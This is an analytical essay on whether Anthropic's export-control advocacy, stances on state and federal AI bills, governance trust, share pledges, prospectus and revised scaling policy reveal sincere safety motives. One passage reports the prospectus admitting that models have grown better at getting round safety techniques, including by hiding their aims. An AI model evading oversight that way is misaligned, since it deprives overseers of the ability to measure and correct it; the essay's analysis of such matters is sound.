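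## Support for chip export controls and AI laws

Anthropic lost a contract with a known value when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Its support for chip export controls and AI laws puts goodwill at risk, and that loss is harder to measure. Often nobody retaliates. But an offended chipmaker can move a customer down its delivery list, or an investor can stay away, without giving a reason, and an official may wait years for a chance to retaliate.

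Suppose that at the start of 2025 Anthropic's managers saw a one-in-ten chance that criticising a chip supplier would delay deliveries and lose the company $200 million in sales. The expected cost would have been $20 million, about 2 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time. But the loss would probably not have happened, and anyone who looked for it afterwards might conclude that Anthropic had risked nothing by criticising the supplier.

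### The quarrel with Nvidia

Under American export controls, companies need a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. The government introduced the controls in October 2022 and has changed the limits several times. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, has the most to lose. It earned about $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion.

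Amodei has campaigned for the chip export controls since January 2025. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had just released a cheap and capable model, which many people took as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei argued in an essay that the controls now mattered more, because later models would need millions of chips. In April, Anthropic asked the Commerce Department to keep, and partly tighten, a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. Anthropic mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed chips with live lobsters. Nvidia accused the company of telling "tall tales", and the Trump administration dropped the rule two weeks later.

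Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and suggested that Amodei thought only Anthropic should build AI. Amodei called that an "outrageous lie" on a podcast (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Nvidia answered that lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source" would make AI less safe, and Anthropic said it stood by its filing. In January 2026, after the US government had agreed to let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip, Amodei told an audience in Davos that this was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The two men still disagreed in December 2026 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). By then Amodei was backing three bills to tighten the controls, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

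Nvidia doesn't seem to have punished Anthropic for these positions. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, as part of a deal in which Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic's managers could have half expected this, because a chipmaker seldom turns away such a large customer.

Anthropic also had other suppliers. It trains and runs much of Claude on chips designed by Amazon and Google, which both own stakes in the company, and in October 2025 it announced a deal for up to a million of Google's chips. A lab with three suppliers risks less by offending one of them, so the one-in-ten guess is probably too high. But it shouldn't be zero, because Anthropic was short of chips in the spring of 2026, and outsiders can't know whether a friendlier customer would have got more of them sooner.

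### Who gains from the controls

The controls help Anthropic by slowing down Chinese labs that sell similar models for much less. But they help OpenAI and Google in the same way, whether or not those companies campaign for them. Suppose tight controls were worth $1 billion to each American lab over several years, and one lab's campaigning made them 2 percentage points more likely. The campaign would have an expected value of $20 million to that lab, the same as the expected cost of annoying its supplier. A profit-seeking lab would be roughly indifferent to campaigning, and would much prefer that a rival did it.

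OpenAI came close to doing that. Its proposals to the White House in March 2025 kept strict limits on chips for China, but by August Altman was telling journalists he doubted such controls worked. Mowshowitz says OpenAI has since stopped supporting them. OpenAI depended more heavily on Nvidia than Anthropic did, so it also had more to gain from staying silent.

However, a company can also support export controls for commercial reasons. In late 2025, Amazon and Microsoft backed a bill that would have required Nvidia to offer its chips to American customers before selling them to China. Both companies buy enormous numbers of chips, and neither was founded to make AI safe. Anthropic had the same commercial reason to want fewer chips exported.

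Anthropic's campaign for chip export controls is only weak evidence of concern about AI risk because, like its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, it could come entirely from the company's view of China. However, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Amodei argues that America can have "the best of both worlds" by regulating its own labs while denying China chips and remote access to data centres. Someone who sincerely wanted American labs to slow down would need a plan like this to stop China catching up.

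### Two California bills

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes. It would also have let the state sue them before any harm occurred. Anthropic asked legislators to drop most of this pre-harm enforcement and a planned new regulator. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it that September.

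Amodei has since given two reasons for his reservations. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay of June 2026, says he had "mixed feelings" because fixed lists of requirements tend to go wrong. In his experience with Anthropic's own rules, requirements that hardly matter can take up 95 per cent of the effort. His other reason, given in a post on X on 7 December 2026, was political. He had thought Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral. He said he had drafted several alternative structures himself, written most of the letter proposing amendments, and telephoned the governor, according to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese report on the post.

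The two explanations are compatible, but the second makes him sound much more supportive of the bill. The amendments also made the bill cheaper for Anthropic to comply with. Still, opposing the bill outright, as Anthropic's competitors did, was the easiest course for a profit-seeking lab.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is less demanding. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic, which already published its rules, endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation was less than the company earned in two hours. OpenAI and Google published similar rules and could have complied almost as easily, yet neither endorsed the bill, so the drawback of endorsing it was evidently political.

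Anthropic had already annoyed the White House that summer. In June Amodei wrote a newspaper essay opposing President Trump's plan for a ten-year freeze on state AI laws and asking for national transparency rules instead (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reports that a November draft blamed laws like SB 53 on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The wording closely follows what Sacks had said about Anthropic a month earlier. This ill will may have made the Pentagon dispute worse. If it did, the endorsement harmed Anthropic far more than any manager would have planned for, but nobody can separate the two quarrels well enough to say how much.

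Later state bills are better evidence. Amodei says that after SB 53 passed, Anthropic pushed for stronger laws in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in passing one in Illinois. The Massachusetts proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic was at odds with both rivals over it. Such frequent evaluations would be a real burden, and the evaluators would presumably sometimes find things Anthropic would rather keep quiet.

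In February 2026, Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group opposes Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from donors who include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic's gift came to about half a day's revenue, so the amount does not show sacrifice. Companies on both sides spend money to get the laws they want, so the important question is whether Anthropic wants laws that would hurt it.

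### Why asking for a law is cheaper than acting alone

Suppose two labs compete for the same customers. If one delays its next model by three months and the other doesn't, the first loses $800 million because customers switch. If a law makes both wait, customers have no newer model to switch to, and each lab loses only $100 million. A lab that thinks its support will make the law 5 percentage points more likely expects to lose $5 million by campaigning for it. A profit-seeking lab could easily accept that loss to be known as the more responsible of the two.

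If a lab campaigns for a law that would slow down both itself and its rival, that is weak evidence about its motives, because a sincere lab and a self-interested one would both do so. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) openly presents this shared effect as a benefit, writing that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

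Employees used the same reasoning in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures from staff of the leading labs, warns that AI may soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. It says each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories include Amodei, Legg, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

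Signing the statement probably took little courage for most signatories. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, so its staff knew their employer approved. The signatories also asked for the ability to slow down but left open whether anyone should use it. Leaders of several competing labs signed, so the statement can't show that any one lab cares more about safety than the others. But some signatories went much further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and that people had to coordinate to survive it.

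### From blocking releases to blocking training

Amodei called for stricter laws as 2026 went on. In the June essay he compared AI models to aircraft and said transparency laws were no longer enough. He wanted outside experts to test the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that presented unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

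In November he set out five principles for legislation, which Stanton describes:

- Labs would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could stop training and internal use as well as releases.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly the access of an employee.
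- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period for each new model.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Parekh thinks the power over training is the most far-reaching idea in the essay and comes close to a licence to train. Anthropic uses its best models to build the next ones, so an official who could stop that work could hurt the company more than one who could only delay a product. Parekh points out that OpenAI's own essay on pacing, published the same day, named no government role or means of enforcement.

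The political scientist Dave Karpf has argued that Amodei's proposals all suit Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but thinks Amodei puts commercial ambition first, because he wasn't worried enough to delay going public. Karpf particularly doubts the embedded evaluators, because he expects them to end up applying for jobs at Anthropic if they sit beside its staff and do similar work for a fifth of the pay.

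Karpf's doubts about the evaluators are convincing, but his broader charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Amodei considered two ways to slow the industry: a limit on computing power for research, and a block on models that become too capable for their safeguards. He now prefers the second because it rewards labs for making models safer. It also suits Anthropic, which has deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, some of which a limit could leave idle. But Karpf was writing in September, and it is hard to see how a power to halt Anthropic's own training runs would give the company an advantage.

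The chance of getting such a law had also changed. In June, Republicans controlled Congress and the White House was wary of strict rules, so Amodei risked little by asking for almost any law, because it was unlikely to pass. By late November, Democrats had won both chambers and were promising to regulate AI, so a request was more likely to have consequences. A bill would still need the president's signature, and Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected a veto. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in *National Review*, Terry (2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

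### The bill that leaked in October

On 16 October, between those two essays, Politico published a confidential draft bill that showed what Anthropic had been asking for in private. Calvin and Amodei soon argued over it. The bill was weaker in several ways than what the June essay proposed, and weaker still than what Amodei asked for six weeks later.

| | June essay | Leaked draft | November essay |
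|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The government, after an outside assessment | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | The government, through a defined process |
| What they can stop | Release | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private bodies it authorises and inspects | Evaluators who register with the department and certify themselves | Government agencies or bodies they license |
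| State laws on frontier AI | Not discussed | Mostly overridden | States mostly free to go further |

Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

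*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Anthropic's draft had better rules on security and on models that escape containment. But it set no standards for evaluators, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that studies AI law, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also require a court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

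The draft would also have overridden California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Amodei had listed all three in June as laws Anthropic supported. Hashim writes that the draft would have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and would not have given the Commerce Department power to update the federal rules. Calvin thinks this would probably have made a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law.

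Hashim thinks the bill puts business interests ahead of safety, but he also sees it as the work of a company that wanted protection after the executive branch had mistreated it. After the Pentagon dispute and the order against Fable, even a sincere company could reasonably want a judge to check the government's decisions. That would explain the court's role, but not why evaluators could certify themselves or why the court would weigh only one side's harm.

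### What Anthropic said about the draft

Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put the company's published framework into legislative language because congressional offices had asked to see it. In an explanation that Mowshowitz reprints, he said that the risk thresholds came from California law and that some members of Congress won't pass any AI bill that leaves states free to regulate. He promised to narrow the part that would override state laws.

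The second point has some merit. The first version of the Obernolte and Trahan bill would also have overridden some state laws, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). LawAI called that version the best federal attempt so far, but wanted Congress to narrow the override before passing the bill. Anthropic could have backed the revised bill and asked for the same change. Instead, it circulated a weaker alternative, which gave legislators a reason to settle for less. It did this as late as September, the month Amodei was publicly calling for a slowdown.

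Cimino also compared the power to block a model with emergency powers over workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that the workplace law lets the government get a temporary order without notifying the employer and argue about it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have had to win the argument before they could block a model.

In his December post, Amodei accepted responsibility for two mistakes. His team had made the text look like a complete bill and had written the section on state laws too broadly. He said he hadn't read the draft because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law. He said that for a real attempt, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington, as he says he did with the wording of SB 1047. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic's position on regulation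 hadn't changed.

That is hard to reconcile with what the company said when the draft leaked in October. A spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented Anthropic's framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The earlier statement deserves more weight, because the company made it before it knew how angry its allies would be. Amodei may well not have read the draft. If so, it is weaker evidence about him than about what Anthropic's policy staff ask for without his oversight.

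The draft is useful evidence partly because Anthropic meant it to stay confidential. A company can win admirers with a public essay, but it sends Congress a private request mainly to get the policy it wants. As a made-up example, suppose that 20 of 100 sincere companies would have circulated such a draft, through carelessness or a wish to compromise, and 50 of 100 profit-seeking ones would have. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that Anthropic was sincere should then lower that confidence to 29 per cent. The push for a tougher law in Massachusetts, which two large rivals resisted, would raise it part of the way back.

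Amodei's later statements go well beyond the draft. In the November essay, he wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. Making these statements required little sacrifice, though they make it more embarrassing to return to the October position.

The December post replied to Bullock, who had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety laws and that people should now judge the company by its actions. According to 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), Amodei answered that Anthropic would support all five of his principles, with federal law mainly as a minimum, and that this would soon be clear. He also promised to lobby for them in person. If the new Congress writes a bill that contains the five principles and leaves state laws in place,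 Anthropic will have to decide whether to support it when its support could help the bill become law.

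## Giving up money and control

A lab that supports a law can change its position the next day, but it can't easily take back shares or board seats once somebody else holds them. A delay stops costing money soon after it ends, while a transfer of money or power keeps limiting what the company can do, even after people with other motives have replaced its founders.

Suppose a lab's managers intend to test every model before release, but each year there is a 10 per cent chance that new managers take over and drop the tests. The tests then have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten years. If dropping them also requires the consent of independent trustees, who refuse half the time, that chance rises to 60 per cent. Managers who care about the tests should want such trustees, while those who only want credit for testing would rather keep the freedom to stop.

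A transfer of money or control is strong evidence about motives only if the founders gave up something valuable, somebody independent now holds it, and the founders can't get it back. Few of the transfers so far meet all three conditions.

### The trust and the board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some freedom to put the public first. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors had a duty to sell, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law permits directors to weigh the public interest without making them accountable to the public.

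Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill this gap. The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. They hold a special share that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan. The trustees would at first elect one of five directors and eventually three, and they would get advance notice of certain major decisions.

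The board now has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the forum user loops (2026), lists who held them in early October 2026. The rules changed when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

| Who fills the seats | October 2026 | After the stock market debut |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4, one of them vacant | 3 |
| The trust, with the consent of a board committee | 0 | 1 |
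| Ordinary stockholders | 2 | 3 |
| Investors with preferred shares | 1 | 0 |

Anthropic expects its founders to control the committee that must approve the trust's fourth director, according to Ortutay. The founders also control the three seats that stockholders fill, because a company owned by the seven of them holds one share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote. The trust can therefore choose only three of the seven directors without the founders' agreement. Gadinis points out that the trustees can't make everyday decisions either. If they disagreed with a decision, they would have to remove directors, and might not be able to remove a majority.

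The trustees haven't always used the power they had. Jay Kreps, one of their four directors, resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty five months later. The vacancy left six directors, with the chief executive able to break a tie, so the trust had no majority during those months. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the trust's own fifth place was also vacant when Anthropic issued its final prospectus.

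Its three remaining directors were Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. They have plenty of experience running large companies, but none is known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

### How the founders can overrule it

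Critics suspected for years that the trust was weaker than it looked. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In October, loops found no such stockholder power in the company's charter and guessed that it was in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

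Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. Employees other than the founders receive a class of stock that has no financial value and lets them vote only on certain matters, presumably including whether to overrule the trust.

The founders have therefore restricted their successors much more than themselves. The trust can't stop the founders while they remain and keep their staff's support. This arrangement is useful if the main danger is that worse leaders take over a good company, but it is weaker evidence about the founders' own motives, because they lose little by limiting a company they no longer run.

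The founders' special share is almost no evidence of sincerity. The company's leaders were planning to hold extra voting power for the first time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Founders would want that power whether they feared that investors would force out a cautious management or simply liked being in charge. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the arrangement with those of Zuckerberg and Musk, who had reasons to want control that did not depend on AI safety.

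The original decision to create the trust is better evidence of the founders' motives. In 2023 the founders had no special share, and they promised an eventual majority of the board to people they could not dismiss. They also risked putting off investors while the company was small and needed money. How much they risked depends on the trust's secret terms, because the promise would have meant little if the trust could easily be abolished.

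Even a board with full legal authority can lose a fight with a popular chief executive. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 soon lost their seats (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). In a similar fight at Anthropic, employees' support would help the founders both legally and practically.

### Shares for the public

On 18 October 2026, two days after Politico published the leaked draft bill, Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises 50 per cent above a set baseline. At the May valuation of $965 billion, the first 5 per cent was worth about $48 billion, at least twenty times what withholding Mythos probably cost.

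But Anthropic has kept control of the shares. They belong to a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the public receives nothing until the fund gives something away. An independent charity would have been legally required to spend the money on charitable purposes. Anthropic says it wanted to be able to switch between forms of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. A later board could use the same freedom to give slowly, or to favour causes that also help the business. Anthropic has promised only that none of the shares will pay for lobbying or political donations.

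The founders also bear only a small part of the gift's cost, because the gift reduces every stockholder's share of the company. Amodei owns about 2 per cent, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026), so he bears roughly $1 billion of the $48 billion cost. Other investors and employees bear most of the rest.

Anthropic's stockholders could recover some of the cost of the gift. Rao (2026) notes in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that the company was preparing a record share sale while the public was turning against AI. If the fund raised Anthropic's value by a little over 5 per cent, for instance by making a heavy tax on AI companies less likely, the stockholders would lose nothing. That is a large effect to expect from one announcement, so the gift probably has a net cost if Anthropic carries it out in full.

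Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and the company matches shares that its employees pledge to donate. About half of the staff take part. Together with Anthropic's new public benefit fund, these commitments cover roughly 20 per cent of the company's shares, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

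One objection is that people find it easiest to give away shares when the price is rising fast. Someone who gives away 80 per cent of $20 million may have to live differently on the remaining $4 million, but someone who gives away 80 per cent of $20 billion keeps $4 billion and can still buy almost anything. Anthropic's stockholders were in a similar position in October. After giving up 5 per cent, they would still own stock worth more than twice the company's whole value in February.

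The objection is right that the givers will hardly miss the money, but they could have sold the same shares for a record sum, and most billionaires give away far less than 80 per cent. A pledge this large, if kept, is therefore good evidence that a founder isn't mainly trying to get rich. It is much weaker evidence about whether a founder wants power or a place in history, the motives Vendrov attributes to Anthropic's people.

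The pledge also only partly protects the founders' judgement. Suppose a long pause would reduce Anthropic's value by $100 billion. A founder with a 2 per cent stake would lose $2 billion, but after an 80 per cent pledge the founder would have kept only $400 million of that. The other $1.6 billion would come out of future donations, and a founder who cares about the causes they would support may resist the pause for that reason. Neither the pledge nor the fund is a direct sacrifice for safety. Anthropic's main example of how it might use the fund is to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

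### Evaluators with an employee's access

A company can also give up some control over what outsiders know. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators without waiting for the law Amodei wants, but that the rest of its plan for slowing AI must wait for the whole industry. If he is right, the training delay in November went further than the company had led investors to expect.

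Evaluators make the company's other promises more believable because they make a broken promise easier to detect. Suppose a lab could save $200 million by skipping a safety test but would lose $500 million if exposed. With a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $50 million, so a profit-seeking lab would skip the test. If having evaluators in the building raised that chance to 60 per cent, the expected penalty would be $300 million, and the same lab would run the test.

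The arrangement works only if evaluators can publish bad news without the company's permission and keep their jobs afterwards. If Anthropic pays them and can end their contracts, it can withdraw their access when they become inconvenient. Karpf's worry that they will end up wanting jobs at Anthropic applies here too. But the company can't make them forget what they have seen, so inviting them in carries a risk that publishing a blog post about transparency doesn't.

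### What Anthropic told investors

Companies have to be more careful in a prospectus than in a blog post. American law lets people who bought shares in a public offering sue over a false statement or a missing fact that would have mattered to investors, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can be liable too. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). If a serious falsehood came to light and the shares fell 10 per cent below the offering price, buyers could claim more than $9 billion.

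That makes the prospectus good evidence of checkable facts, such as who elects the directors. It is weaker evidence of good intentions, because statements about them are usually too vague to sue over. Ortutay points out that Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but that the phrase was not binding.

Anthropic tells investors that it has a duty to balance profit against the public good. That duty doesn't require it to put safety first. But the company also warns that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. An investor who dislikes an expensive delay therefore can't do much except sell.

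According to Nolan, Anthropic acknowledged that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also acknowledged that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, which may make the company less able to measure how well aligned they are. Anthropic also warned that the Pentagon dispute could damage its reputation however the courts rule, and that customers might delay buying or demand extra protection in their contracts.

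Such warnings are frightening but partly routine. A company can get into trouble for leaving out a risk but hardly ever for listing one that never happens, so its lawyers list everything. Anthropic spent about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its IPO filing on risks. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else, but that is to be expected in a document written for investors. The warnings evidently didn't frighten many buyers away, so they can't have cost the company much.

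The prospectus also lists spending commitments that make future sacrifices harder, as Zinner points out. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The $117 billion it kept from the share sales would cover that first year even with no revenue, so it can afford a pause now. But the total commitment is about eleven times its annualised revenue in October. A future chief executive who wanted to stop for a year would still have to pay the suppliers, so the contracts may restrict successors at least as firmly as the trust does, but by making safety sacrifices harder.

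### A company with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence has avoided much of that pressure by not selling a product. Its researchers have no launch dates to meet and no customers who might leave for a rival with a better model.

But Sutskever and his co-founders didn't give anyone else the power to hold the company to its plan. The founders could announce a product tomorrow, and no outside trustee is publicly known to have the right to stop them. One of the three, Daniel Gross, left for Meta about a year after they started the company, so Sutskever's intentions now matter even more. Anthropic's trust is weak while its founders stay, but it at least gives outsiders some legal power if they leave.

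The decision also costs nothing if the company has no model that people would pay for. If it does have one, the cost grows each year, because rivals now earn tens of billions of dollars from theirs. In that case, continued restraint would be much better evidence of sincerity than the founders' original promise, which investors rewarded immediately. The company has disclosed too little about its models for outsiders to tell whether it has one it could sell.

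## What reversals do to earlier signals

At Safe Superintelligence and some other labs, restraint depends on the lab keeping its own promises, and several of the others have already broken theirs. When a lab does that, we have to work out which of its earlier signals are still evidence of its motives.

A lab can't recover lost sales by changing its policy later. Anthropic gave up sales by holding back Claude in 2022, so that delay is still evidence about the people who ran the company then. By contrast, a lab gives up almost nothing by making a promise, so a promise is a signal only if breaking it would hurt the lab.

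A reversal can still change how we interpret an old sacrifice. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a monopolist that gives way reveals that it was only imitating a tough one when it fought earlier. A lab that drops a promise may also have been pretending, but this inference is weaker, because a sincere lab can change its mind about what makes the world safer.

### How one broken promise cheapens the rest

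Suppose labs can promise to pause training if their safeguards fall behind, which has an even chance of happening. A pause would cost $2 billion, while making the promise immediately brings in goodwill worth $200 million.

If everyone expects a broken promise to cost a lab $3 billion in lost staff, customers and political support, a profit-seeking lab would rather pause than break it. Promising then has an expected cost of $1 billion, five times what it brings in, so the lab won't promise. A sincere lab that would have paused anyway loses nothing by promising.

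Now suppose one lab breaks its promise and loses only $100 million. Other labs learn that they can collect the $200 million and face an expected penalty of $50 million, so every profit-seeking lab will promise to pause.

Real labs don't calculate so exactly. If labs expect to lose a lot by breaking the promise, 90 of 100 sincere labs might make it, along with 30 of 100 profit-seeking ones. Someone who thought a lab was 50 per cent likely to be sincere should then raise that to 75 per cent when the lab makes the promise. If labs expect to lose little by breaking it, 75 of the profit-seeking labs might make it instead of 30, and the promise should raise the estimate only to about 55 per cent.

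A lab that breaks a safety promise bears only part of the damage, because the reversal also affects labs that have not broken theirs. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one.

After a reversal, a lab's older promises are still some evidence of its motives, because their value as evidence depends on the penalty managers expected at the time for breaking them. But managers know better than outsiders how easily they can rewrite their own rules, so a reversal should also make us trust the older promises somewhat less.

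### From a pause to a recommendation

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. It planned to test for dangerous abilities each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. If a test gave a warning and the next level of security wasn't ready, it would stop training.

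Anthropic also tried to rule out competitors' behavior as an excuse, writing in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked disaster. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but it later dropped that promise.

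The policy also said that Anthropic could amend it with the board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the company presented the pause as more than a passing intention. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, described the rules as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the pause perhaps their most notable part.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed, or was about to cross, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

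Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic turned the strictest requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, warning that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table shows what each version required if Anthropic's safeguards weren't ready.

| Situation | 2023 | 2024–25 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
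| A rival has already crossed the threshold without good safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | No promise to pause |
| Anthropic would cross first, with rivals some months behind | Pause | Pause, unless a rival is about to cross | No promise to pause |
| Anthropic has a clear lead and a model that could greatly speed up research | Pause | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |

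The change in the middle row is the most important, because the leading labs are usually only months apart. Anthropic also promised to match its competitors' safety, and to delay its most capable models if necessary, but only if it had strong evidence that all the relevant competitors had the risks under control.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

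Holden Karnofsky gives a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, led the rewriting and had pushed for it for about a year. He thought a unilateral pause might sometimes be right, but didn't want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

One of Karnofsky's reasons was that nobody could tell when a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic had switched on its ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk from biological weapons was high. Karnofsky expected that a lab that paused while the risk was this uncertain would look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

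Karnofsky also thought Anthropic couldn't realistically meet the next set of requirements. Protecting models from theft by governments might require pausing for several years, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two. Staff therefore knew that declaring a threshold crossed could be "extremely damaging to the company". Karnofsky didn't think they had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt pressure to conclude that a model was safe.

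This is a good argument against the old rule, because a promise that gives a company a reason to misjudge danger can do harm. But by making this argument, the company also admits that keeping the promise was about to become expensive.

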